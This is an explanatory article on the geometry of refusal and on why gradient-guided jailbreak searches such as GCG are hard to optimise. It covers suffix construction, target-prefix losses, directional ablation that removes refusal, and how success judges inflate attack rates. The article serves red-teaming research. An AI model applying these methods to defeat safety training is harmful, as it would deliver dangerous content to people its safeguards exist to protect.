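# What the Difficulty of Optimizing Jailbreaks Reveals About the Geometry of Refusal

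## Refusal training, suffix attacks and the question they raise

A chat model is a large language model trained to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse some of them. If someone asks for help with a robbery or a scam, it usually apologises briefly and declines. Researchers call this behaviour refusal, and they call the fine-tuning that produces it safety training. A jailbreak is an input that gets the harmful answer anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, using role-play and invented pretexts. Since 2023, computers have also been able to find them by searching for text that prevents the refusal when added to the request.

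These searches often work, but they can take hundreds of steps, and they often fail and have to restart from a different string. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, has found that refusal in many open models depends on something close to a single direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. If refusal depends on something so simple, it is odd that strings that defeat it are so hard to find. Safety training may have effects beyond that direction, or the difficulty may come from the search method and have little to do with refusal.

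### How a model learns to refuse

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) divides the training of a language model into three stages. In pretraining, the model gains most of its abilities by learning to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Instruction fine-tuning then teaches it to respond to requests, after which it will attempt any task within its abilities, harmful or not. The last stage is safety fine-tuning.

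The simplest kind of safety training works by example. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals, and mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model does not end up refusing everything. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the quantity that this training lowers:

$$L = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(\text{request}, \text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{benign}} \ell(\text{request}, \text{answer})$$

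$\ell$ is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the wanted response, so lowering it makes that response more likely. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on safety.

Developers usually go further. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained a family of open chat models that many jailbreak studies use as a target. Annotators first wrote adversarial requests and safe responses to them. After a few thousand of these demonstrations, the team switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compared several answers to the same request and picked the safest, and the team trained a separate reward model to predict these choices, then trained the chat model further towards answers that scored well. The team also put a safety instruction in front of adversarial requests, collected the more careful answers that resulted, and trained the model to give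 them without the instruction. An early version wrote a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars when prompted to, but a later version declined and explained why.

This kind of training draws a boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, and the boundary can depend heavily on wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge but refused when a second prompt asked for the same information in more suspicious terms. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three different methods to train three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to refuse, and found that the method changed how the models computed refusal internally.

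### Why the ability to answer survives

The later Llama 2 would not write the scam email, but it had lost little of its ability to do so. No term in the formula above rewards removing that ability. The half that covers harmful requests only raises the probability of a refusal, and a small change to the network can achieve that while leaving what it learned in pretraining intact.

Several experiments suggest that this is roughly what happens. Jain and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, and that the changes mainly affected how the model processed unsafe inputs. They worked mostly with small models and synthetic data, and checked their results on Llama models. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT2-medium, a small older model, after preference training had made its output less toxic. They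 concluded that its earlier capabilities were "not removed, but rather bypassed", and they restored the toxic behaviour with a simple intervention.

A more direct test is to switch refusal off and measure what the model can still do. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by making a small edit to the weights of open chat models. The edited Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with 79.9 before the edit. Most other scores changed about as little, but scores fell consistently on a truthfulness test whose topics are close to those that models refuse to discuss.

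A model that merely refuses to share knowledge still has it, and differs greatly from one that never learned it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text on dual-use biology out of the pretraining data. The resulting models withstood as many as 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them that knowledge, whereas existing safeguards added after pretraining fail within several hundred steps or fewer, according to the paper.

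### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model can process text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers known as its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then works on each token's vector by itself. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. For token $i$ at layer $l$:

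$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The model uses the last layer's activation to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

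The input to a chat model also contains a template, made up of fixed tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's turn begins. Users normally cannot change these tokens. The model computes the first token of its answer at the last template token, so that position is a natural place to look for refusal.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, compared the last template token with the last token of the request. They fine-tuned eight chat models on innocuous data, such as general instructions and maths problems, to produce 138 variants. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. They had also fitted a probe on each original model, a linear classifier that tells harmful from harmless requests by their activations. At the end of the request,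 the original probe still separated the two groups almost perfectly in every variant, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last template token, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the variants with weakened refusal. So refusal can weaken while recognition of harmful requests stays intact. However, the probe shows only that the activations carry this information, and the model may not be using it.

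### Projection onto a direction

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose an activation is $a = (4, 2)$ and a direction is $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. The amount of $a$ that lies along $r$ is their dot product, 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. The projection of $a$ onto $r$ is that amount times $r$, or (2.4, 3.2). Subtracting the projection from $a$ leaves (1.6, −1.2), which has no component along $r$.

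Suppose $r$ is a refusal direction, meaning that adding it to the activations raises refusal and removing it lowers refusal. Directional ablation applies the subtraction just shown at every layer and every token. To measure how strongly a prompt expresses the direction, researchers use the scalar projection of $a$ onto $r$, here 4, or divide it by the length of $a$ (about 4.47) to get the cosine similarity, here 0.89.

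Suppose extra text after the request moves the activation to (3, −1). The component along $r$ is now 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, so the text has pushed the activation 3 units back along the refusal direction. It has also moved the activation 1 unit sideways. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati et al., 2025) defines both quantities and measures them for real attacks. If a single direction controlled refusal, the sideways shift should matter little.

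### Adversarial suffixes

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, usually gibberish to humans, that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request to stop the model from refusing. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known search for such strings, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which builds a suffix by changing one token at a time.

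Nobody can try every suffix. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, ten free positions already allow about 6 × 10<sup>44</sup> of them. The search needs a number that shows whether it is getting warmer, and for this the attacker picks a target prefix, a few opening words that a compliant answer might begin with. The loss for a suffix $s$ is then

$$L(s) = -\log p(\text{target prefix} \mid \text{request}, s)$$

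and the search tries to lower it, in the hope that a model which has begun to comply will carry on.

GCG also uses gradients to pick promising changes, by estimating how each possible swap would affect the loss. Computing gradients requires full access to the model's weights, called white-box access, which anyone can get by downloading an open model but customers of a closed model don't have. However, suffixes built on open models sometimes work on closed ones too. Zou and colleagues built theirs on small open models and reported success rates of up to 84% against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 2.1% against Anthropic's Claude.

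### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of requests for which an attack obtains an answer that a judge counts as harmful. The judge, $J$, is a rule or a model that takes a request and an answer and returns 1 or 0. For $n$ requests and up to $K$ attempts at each, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write a common version as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[J = 1 \text{ for at least one answer to request } i\big]$$

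Success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 90 attempts would succeed about 60% of the time, since 1 − 0.99<sup>90</sup> ≈ 0.6. Repetition can be enough even without an attack. The same team sent Llama 2-7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times with no attack, and a judge using a scoring rubric counted a success for half of the requests, although some of the outputs were incoherent or off topic.

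Other studies, including that of Ball and colleagues, fix one suffix and count how many requests it works on. This is also called a success rate, but it measures something different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable when the underlying quantities are comparable and the judge measures them accurately. Judges range from lists of refusal phrases to trained classifiers and language models with written criteria, and their results can differ greatly. Nguyen and colleagues scored one attack at 96.0% with phrase matching and 2.7% with a rubric.

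Attack effort is the number of steps, restarts or model evaluations an attack uses before it succeeds. Two models with the same success rate can differ widely in attack effort. This measure also depends on the judge, because the count ends when the judge labels the attack successful.

### The models behind the evidence

The searches and the internal measurements both need a model's weights, so most of the evidence comes from open models, typically with about 1 to 14 billion parameters and many of them from 2023 to 2025. Cao and colleagues studied models with up to 32 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues went up to 72 billion, but warn that their findings may not hold for larger or proprietary models. Training has also changed. Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies an answer's safety score by its helpfulness score, so a partial but safe answer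 can now score higher than a flat refusal.

Companies also put defences around the model. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its first separate classifiers, which check inputs and outputs for harmful content, had cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. OpenAI lists new robustness training, jailbreak testing and monitoring of the model's full working, including its chains of thought, among the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. An attack on a product with such defences may fail because a filter caught it, and that failure is not evidence about refusal inside the model.

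### What a hard search could mean

A search that runs for hundreds of steps against an open chat model with no filters could fail to find a working suffix for any of three reasons. The search method may be weak and miss suffixes that work. The objective may be badly chosen, so that lowering the loss does not bring the search closer to a harmful answer. Or refusal may be robust, so that working suffixes are rare or absent and even a perfect search would struggle to find one. The failure is evidence about how deep safety training goes only if refusal is robust. The other two explanations concern the attacker's tools, and an attacker with better tools would not face the same difficulty.

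Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested search methods separately from refusal. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce a very unlikely token, then gave the same problems to existing search methods, knowing that each had a solution. The better method failed on nearly 90% of them, and it still failed on about 70% when it had ten times as many tokens to work with. GPT-2 has no safety training, so refusal cannot explain these failures.

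Progress in search methods suggests the same conclusion. Zou and colleagues found that GCG produced the exact target text for 88% of targets, while one earlier method did so for 25% and two others never did. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) later used stronger searches to break 12 published defences. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

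A bad objective is harder to spot because the loss can fall steadily while the attack still fails. The target prefix stands in for a harmful answer, but either can appear without the other. Testers of early Llama 2 versions saw answers that began by calling the content inappropriate and then supplied it. Carlini and colleagues saw Vicuna, another open chat model, produce the abusive phrase they were aiming for and then say it was only joking. A search for specific opening words would miss the Llama answers and accept Vicuna's.

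To attribute the difficulty of optimizing a jailbreak to refusal, one has to change only the refusal and keep the search and objective fixed, for instance by running the same search on the same model before and after directional ablation. If the search takes much less effort once refusal is gone, refusal was causing much of the difficulty. If the search stays about as slow, safety training was probably not the main obstacle.

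## Why gradients guide the token search poorly

GCG chooses which token changes to test by estimating how much each one would lower the loss. The estimates are poor, so it has to test hundreds of changes to find one worth making. This can make the search slow against any model, regardless of how safety training has changed it. How much of the difficulty comes from poor estimates depends on why they are wrong and how much they still help.

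### One step of GCG

GCG starts with an arbitrary suffix and changes one token per step. It first uses the gradient of the loss to predict how the loss would change if any token in the vocabulary were placed at any position in the suffix. For each position, it shortlists the tokens with the lowest predicted loss, then draws a random batch of single-token changes from these shortlists. It runs the model on each changed suffix to compute the actual loss and starts the next step from the suffix with the lowest loss.

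The gradient doesn't have to be exact, because GCG only uses it to propose candidates and then chooses among them by their measured losses. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged.

Attackers combined shortlists with exact checks before GCG existed. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 survey, describes one such method and notes that the assumptions behind gradient estimates probably fail in most cases, although the attacks usually succeed anyway.

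AutoPrompt, an earlier method that GCG outperformed in the original experiments, picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG tests replacements at all positions. The difference mattered most on Llama-2, where Zou and colleagues obtained the exact target text in 57% of cases with GCG and 3% with AutoPrompt, using the same number of tests per step.

### The size of the problem

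With Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, possible 20-token suffixes. But from any one of them, there are only 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible single-token changes. If a working suffix exists, it is at most 20 such changes away from any starting suffix, and the hard part is knowing which changes to make.

Testing all 640,000 changes would find the best one, but the search would have to repeat this at every step. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a standard GCG run uses about 256,000 model evaluations per request, so an entire run tests fewer suffixes than an exhaustive search would test in its first step. In a small check on five cases, about 6% of the tests were of suffixes that the search had already tried.

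With so few tests available, a great deal depends on the quality of the shortlist.

### The linear approximation

Each token has an embedding, so swapping one token for another moves a point in embedding space. Let $e_{\text{old}}$ be the embedding of the current token at position $i$, $e_{\text{new}}$ the embedding of a candidate, and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. GCG in effect uses the estimate

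$$L(\text{new suffix}) \approx L(\text{old suffix}) + g_i \cdot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

This is a first-order, or linear, approximation. It assumes the loss keeps changing at its current rate all the way from the old token to the new one. Its appeal is that it takes little compute, since after one gradient computation, predictions for all 640,000 changes require only dot products.

An example with one-dimensional embeddings shows how the estimate fails. Suppose the loss at $x$ is $(x-1)^2$ and the current token is at 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. The linear approximation predicts a loss of $1 - 2x$ for a token at $x$.

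| Candidate's position | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | 4 |

The prediction is almost exact for the nearby token. For the token at 3, the predicted loss is below zero, which is impossible for a negative log-probability. A search that followed the ranking would try that token first and raise the loss from 1 to 4, when the token at 1 would have brought it to zero.

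The ranking also favors distant tokens, because a dot product grows with the length of a move as well as its alignment with the gradient. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that GCG can therefore rank a long move in a poor direction above a shorter one in a better direction. The approximation is also least reliable for long moves, because the terms it leaves out grow faster than the distance, roughly with its square if the loss is smooth.

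In *Functional Homotopy*, Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) prove that the token GCG ranks first is the best choice under the linear approximation, so the trouble lies in the approximation itself. GCG needs hundreds of candidates per step, whereas one would be enough if gradients accurately reflected the effect of each replacement, as *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) observes.

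### Small moves in images, large moves in text

Gradients became the standard tool for attacking image classifiers because an attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount, stay in the region where the linear approximation is accurate, and compute a fresh gradient before the next step. A text attack has to replace one whole token with another, which can move the input outside that region in a single step.

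*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to its nearest neighbour, defining distance as the largest difference in any single coordinate. The closest pair was 0.030 apart, and the median distance to the nearest neighbour was 0.106. Even the smallest possible token swap was therefore 30 times larger than the perturbations of 0.001 that the paper studied. GCG's jumps will usually be longer still, because it isn't restricted to nearest neighbours. BERT-tiny is not a chat model, and distances in a modern one may differ, but every language model with a fixed vocabulary has gaps between its token embeddings.

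### Predicted order and true order

Wang and colleagues tested how well gradients rank tokens, using 20 harmful requests and four suffix positions for each. At every position, they tried every token in the vocabulary and recorded the loss. For Llama-2, this produced 80 complete rankings from about 2.6 million evaluations. They then compared the true order with the order the gradient predicted.

Their measure was rank-biased overlap, which computes the share of items two lists have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, then averages those shares. In an example from Ecosyste.ms' *rbo* page, which documents a software package for the measure, the lists 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 have shares of 1, ½ and 1, so their overlap is 0.833.

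The gradient's order had an overlap of 0.517 with the true order on Llama-3, 0.507 on Vicuna, 0.506 on Llama-2 and 0.503 on Mistral, another open chat model. Random orders scored about 0.50. For small changes to images, the overlap is usually above 0.90.

The image figure comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, and their full results point to the cause of the gap. They ranked 28 tiny distortions of each image by predicted and by actual loss, and found overlaps of 0.92 and 0.93 on two networks. When they repeated this with rotations, zooms, blurs and similar changes, which altered the pixels roughly 80 to 100 times as much, the overlap fell to 0.55, barely above the 0.52 expected by chance for lists of that length. Since gradients also fail on images when the moves are large, we don't need language or refusal to explain why they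 fail on text.

The overlaps for text are less damning than they look, though. Two random orders of $n$ items share on average a fraction $d/n$ of their top $d$. If every depth counts equally, the expected overlap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\frac{d}{n} = \frac{n+1}{2n}$$

or almost exactly 0.50 for a vocabulary of 32,000. This matches the random scores in the experiment, so the measure must have given about the same weight to depth 20,000 as to depth 20. GCG only uses the top of the list. Suppose a gradient ranked the best 250 tokens perfectly and put all the others in random order. It would be an excellent guide for GCG, yet its overlap would be only about 0.53 with 32,000 tokens, and about 0.51 with Llama-3's 128,256. The real gradient scored slightly higher than that on Llama-3. The overlap shows that gradients rank the vocabulary as a whole very badly, but it can't show whether the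 shortlists are any good.

### Inside the shortlist

Li and colleagues looked only at the leading candidates. They optimised a suffix of a single token for 100 steps, and at every tenth step compared the predicted and actual ranks of the top 64 candidates, which gave 640 pairs. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient:

$$\text{concordance} = \frac{2\,\text{cov}(p, a)}{\text{var}(p) + \text{var}(a) + (\bar{p} - \bar{a})^2}$$

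Here $p$ is the predicted rank, $a$ is the actual rank, and a bar marks the mean. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and unrelated rankings score about 0. Since both sets contain the same ranks, from 1 to 64, the coefficient reduces to an ordinary correlation.

The correlation was 0.044, so the order within the shortlist was close to useless. Adjusting the predictions for each candidate's distance from the current token raised the correlation to 0.285. This supports the idea that distance causes part of the error, although a correlation of 0.285 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in rank. The test was small, and a one-token suffix is an unusual case. The test also left out every token that the gradient had already rejected, so the gradient could still have been good at selecting the shortlist, even though it ranked the tokens within it poorly.

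*ADAPT* (2026) provides evidence on both points from feature visualisation, a task unrelated to refusal in which researchers search for text that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. They can use GCG's estimate to guide this search. Among GCG's candidates, the swaps that improved the result were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking. When the researchers instead drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, they found more improvements among tokens with high gradient ranks, but also many among tokens with low ranks. The gradient therefore helps somewhat in choosing a shortlist of tokens, but very little in ordering the tokens within it.

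### Gradients against random substitution

*Functional Homotopy* concludes that token gradients offer only a marginal improvement over random selection. Its attack results test this more directly. Wang and colleagues ran GCG on 200 harmful requests and compared it with a search that worked the same way but picked its candidate tokens at random. A trained judge decided which answers were harmful. The table gives the attack success rates. On Mistral and Vicuna, nearly every attack had succeeded by step 500, so the team stopped there.

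| Model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, 1,000 steps | Random, 500 steps | Random, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 53.5% | 63.5% | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 44.5% | 59.0% | 33.5% | 47.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | – | 98.5% | – |
| Vicuna 7B | 99.5% | – | 99.5% | – |

At equal numbers of steps, gradients clearly help on both Llama models. After 1,000 steps the advantage is 26 percentage points on Llama-2 and 12 on Llama-3. (An appendix gives GCG's result on Llama-2 as 69.5%, which would make the advantage larger.)

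However, the team found that a step with gradients took 85% longer than a random one, so 500 steps of GCG took about as long as 900 random steps. The table's closest match in running time is between GCG at 500 steps and random substitution at 1,000, which gives random search slightly more time. GCG still wins on Llama-2, by 53.5% to 37.5%. On Llama-3 it trails by 44.5% to 47.0%, but that difference is five requests out of 200 and could easily be chance.

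Even this comparison may understate how useful gradients are. *Claudini* (2026) uses the standard estimate that the backward pass, which produces the gradient, takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. A step of GCG needs one gradient and several hundred forward passes to test its candidates, so the gradient should account for around 1% of the arithmetic. Zou and colleagues describe the forward evaluations as "by far the dominant computation". Running time depends on more than arithmetic, but the 85% probably reflects a particular implementation or its use of memory. With a more efficient implementation, comparing methods at equal time would be closer to comparing them at equal steps, and gradients would be ahead on both models.

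An almost random ranking can help this much because GCG keeps only the best of several hundred candidates at each of hundreds of steps. If one change in 1,000 is very good, a random batch of 500 has a 39% chance of containing at least one. If the shortlist doubles the share of very good changes, the chance rises to 63%. That doubling would barely change the rank overlap, but over hundreds of steps it could decide whether the search succeeds.

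At least on Llama-2, then, gradients barely help rank candidate tokens, but they do help the attack as a whole. Researchers still treat them as optional. *TROPT* (2026), an open framework that collects 14 token-search methods, includes versions of GCG-style search that don't use gradients.

The gradient's ranking was no better on Mistral and Vicuna than on the Llama models, but random substitution succeeded on almost every request to Mistral and Vicuna. Poor gradients make the search inefficient on all of these models, so they can't explain why it takes so much longer on Llama-2 than on Vicuna. Some property of the models themselves must explain the difference. Safety training is an obvious candidate, since the team describes Vicuna as weakly aligned and the Llama models as more robustly trained, but the models differ in other ways too.

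### The NP-hardness theorem

*Functional Homotopy* also proves that finding the input that minimises a language model's loss is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast general method for solving it would yield fast methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found a fast general method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

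The proof starts from 3SAT, a logic puzzle already known to be NP-hard. The puzzle consists of a list of clauses, each with three conditions, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the letters satisfies every clause. Wang and colleagues show how to turn any such puzzle into a small neural network:

1. Each letter becomes an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false. The network also computes 1 minus each input, to represent "is false".
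2. For each clause, the network adds up the three relevant values and caps the sum at 1. The result is 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 if none does.
3. The network adds up the results for all the clauses and outputs the negative of the total.

With $k$ clauses, the output can reach $-k$ only if a single assignment satisfies all of them. For the clauses "A or B or not C" and "not A or B or C", the output is $-2$ if A and C are true and B is false, because both clauses hold. If only A is true, the second clause fails and the output is $-1$. A method that could always find the lowest output would therefore solve every 3SAT puzzle. The theorem makes no assumptions about the language model's structure, so the proof can place this small network inside the model and link the network's output to the loss on a target prefix.

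This worst-case result means that no fast method can work for every possible network, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. It doesn't show whether the networks people train are among the hard ones. Solvers for 3SAT and related problems quickly handle many large problems from industry, because practical problems often have structure that the worst cases lack. An attacker also needs only a suffix that works, not the best one, and there may be many. Moreover, NP-hardness concerns how computation time grows with input length, whereas GCG usually works with a suffix of fixed length.

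The proof doesn't involve refusal, so the theorem would also hold for a search that tried to make a model with no safety training begin its answer with a remark about the weather. It applies equally to Llama-2 and to Vicuna, where random substitution succeeded on 99.5% of the requests.

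## Why a low loss does not mean the model complies

Even a search that always found the suffix with the lowest loss could fail to jailbreak a model, because the loss measures only how likely the model is to begin its response with the target prefix, and the model can still refuse after that. Some of the difficulty of finding a jailbreak therefore comes from optimizing for the prefix rather than for a harmful answer.

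### What the loss measures

The probability of a whole target prefix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the prefix consists of the tokens $t_1$ to $t_H$, the loss for a suffix $s$ is

$$L(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid \text{request}, s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

A loss of 0 means the model is certain to begin with the prefix. A loss of 0.5 means the probability that it does so is about 61%, and a loss of 2 means about 14%. These losses are summed over the tokens in the prefix. Some papers divide the sum by the number of tokens, so their losses are not directly comparable with these.

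The loss is summed only up to the end of the target prefix. Zou and colleagues considered using a complete harmful answer as the target, but most requests have many possible answers, and the model may be more likely to give one that the attacker didn't choose. A complete answer would also tie the suffix to a single request. With a target as short as "Sure", the search could settle on a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke. They therefore chose a prefix that agrees to help and then restates the request.

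This choice assumes that a model which has begun to comply will continue. Zou and colleagues describe the model as switching into a kind of "mode" in which the harmful content follows. That is plausible, because text that introduces instructions is usually followed by them. The assumption would hold best if safety training mainly affected the first few tokens of an answer.

The chance of a harmful answer also depends on what happens after the opening:

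$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{prefix})\,P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{prefix}) + P(\text{other opening})\,P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{other opening})$$

The loss depends only on $P(\text{prefix})$. Lowering the loss makes compliance more likely if the model usually complies after the prefix and usually refuses after other openings. But a new suffix can change those two tendencies, and the search doesn't measure them.

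### A worked example

Suppose the target prefix is "Sure, here is". The table gives made-up probabilities for two suffixes, ignoring punctuation.

| | Suffix A | Suffix B |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" as the first word | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| "here" after "Sure" | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| "is" after "Sure, here" | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Whole prefix | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Loss | 0.21 | 1.82 |

GCG would keep suffix A because its loss is far lower. Suppose the software always picks the most probable word. With suffix A, the answer begins "Sure, here is", but the most probable next word is "why", and the model goes on to explain why it can't help. With suffix B, the most probable first word is "First", at 0.70, and the model begins giving the instructions immediately. Suffix B gets the harmful answer even though the target prefix never appears.

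### The same failures in real models

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows an attack on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B that resembles suffix A. GCG had raised the probability of the prefix above 60%, but the model completed the answer harmlessly. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) describes a case in which Gemma 2 2B gave the whole prefix, including the restated request, and then declined in bold type to provide information on illegal activities.

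A model can also comply when the loss is high. Geisler and colleagues saw models refuse in their first sentences and then give the harmful answer. GCG would probably discard a suffix that produces this kind of answer if its loss is high.

A suffix's success may depend partly on effects that the loss doesn't measure. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examines about 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, including in a test where the researchers supplied the opening of the answer themselves. A suffix that only made the opening likely would not help in this test, yet most of the suffixes still led to more jailbreaks than random suffixes did. Two suffixes with the same loss can therefore differ in how well they work.

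### Loss and success during a search

A search that doesn't check whether the model complies can find an adversarial text that works and then replace it. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) reports attacks on LLaDA, a model that doesn't have to write its answer from left to right. When the adversarial text was placed before the request, the share of attacks that had a working text at some step was 11 percentage points higher than the share that ended with one. In *TACS*, Xiao (2026) found that keeping the lowest-loss candidate at every step is short-sighted, because the loss kept falling while success came late, in irregular bursts, and then levelled off.

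Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on four open models and tested it on closed models at different stages of the run. The loss fell sharply in the first half of the run and only slightly in the second. Success on the closed models rose at first, then declined while the loss was still falling. They suspect that the suffix had become too specialised to the open models. This is weaker evidence that loss and success can diverge on the model under attack, because the loss was measured on the open models and the success rate on the closed ones.

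The comparison of GCG with AutoPrompt gives more direct evidence. GCG led by 63 percentage points on Vicuna and 54 on Llama-2 when the goal was to produce an exact target text. When the goal was compliance with a harmful request, its lead shrank to 4 points on Vicuna and 11 on Llama-2. The exact texts may have been harder targets than compliant openings, but the results still show that a method can be much better at producing a chosen text without being much better at jailbreaking.

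Winninger and colleagues attacked Llama 3.2 1B with one harmful request and collected 160 candidate suffixes. The candidate with the lowest loss, 0.076, failed, while candidates with losses near 0.11 succeeded, including the one with the best harmfulness score. Their loss was calculated from the model's internal activations rather than the probability of a target prefix, so the mismatch isn't limited to one kind of loss. But this is a single example, and 92 of the 160 candidates worked, so the lowest-loss candidate would have had a 43% chance of failing even if loss had no bearing on success. The example shows that the lowest loss doesn't guarantee success, but not how closely the two are related.

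Lowering the prefix loss seems to make the model less likely to refuse, but it has little effect on how harmful the answer is when the model doesn't refuse. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG made refusals rarer as the search went on, but did not make the compliant answers more likely to be highly harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated answers from different stages of several attacks, and the harm they saw stayed roughly level. This is consistent with the first result, because the raters saw only answers that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which would have removed most refusals.

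### How the judge changes the result

The simplest judge has a list of refusal phrases and counts any answer that contains none of them as a success. Like the prefix loss, it doesn't measure whether the answer contains anything harmful, so a vague, incoherent or off-topic answer can pass.

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) scored GCG both by phrase matching and by asking OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each answer was harmful. Nguyen and colleagues compared phrase matching with a model that used a written rubric to score how specific and convincing each answer was. The table gives GCG's success rates.

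| Study | Model | Phrase matching | Judging meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 34% | 18% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | 90% | 34% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 74% | 28% |

Phrase matching gives a higher rate than the rubric in every row, by 16 to 56 percentage points. Averaged over all eight kinds of attack that Nguyen and colleagues tried, it gave 68.3% and the rubric 26.8%. But phrase matching can also undercount. When the attack reworded requests to be more persuasive, Vicuna's rate was 92% by phrase matching and 100% by the rubric, presumably because some harmful answers happened to contain a listed phrase.

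The choice of judge can also exaggerate the benefit of a change to the search. Tan and colleagues tested a variant of GCG that raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 1B from 68.7% to 73.6%, as measured by phrase matching. When GPT-4o was the judge, the difference was within the margin of error.

The scoring method also affects how much harder one model looks to jailbreak than another. GCG succeeded on Vicuna 56 percentage points more often than on Llama 2 by phrase matching, but only 16 points more often by the rubric. The rubric also counted 24% of Vicuna's answers to the unaltered requests as successes, and none of Llama 2's, so GCG added only 10 points on Vicuna, compared with 18 on Llama 2. With only 50 requests per model, the difference between those two gains is four requests and could be chance. Still, Vicuna's apparent weakness in this test came mostly from answers that avoided refusal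 phrases without giving much harmful content. Wang and colleagues had near-total success on Vicuna with a trained judge and longer runs, which suggests that the rubric's low figure isn't definitive either.

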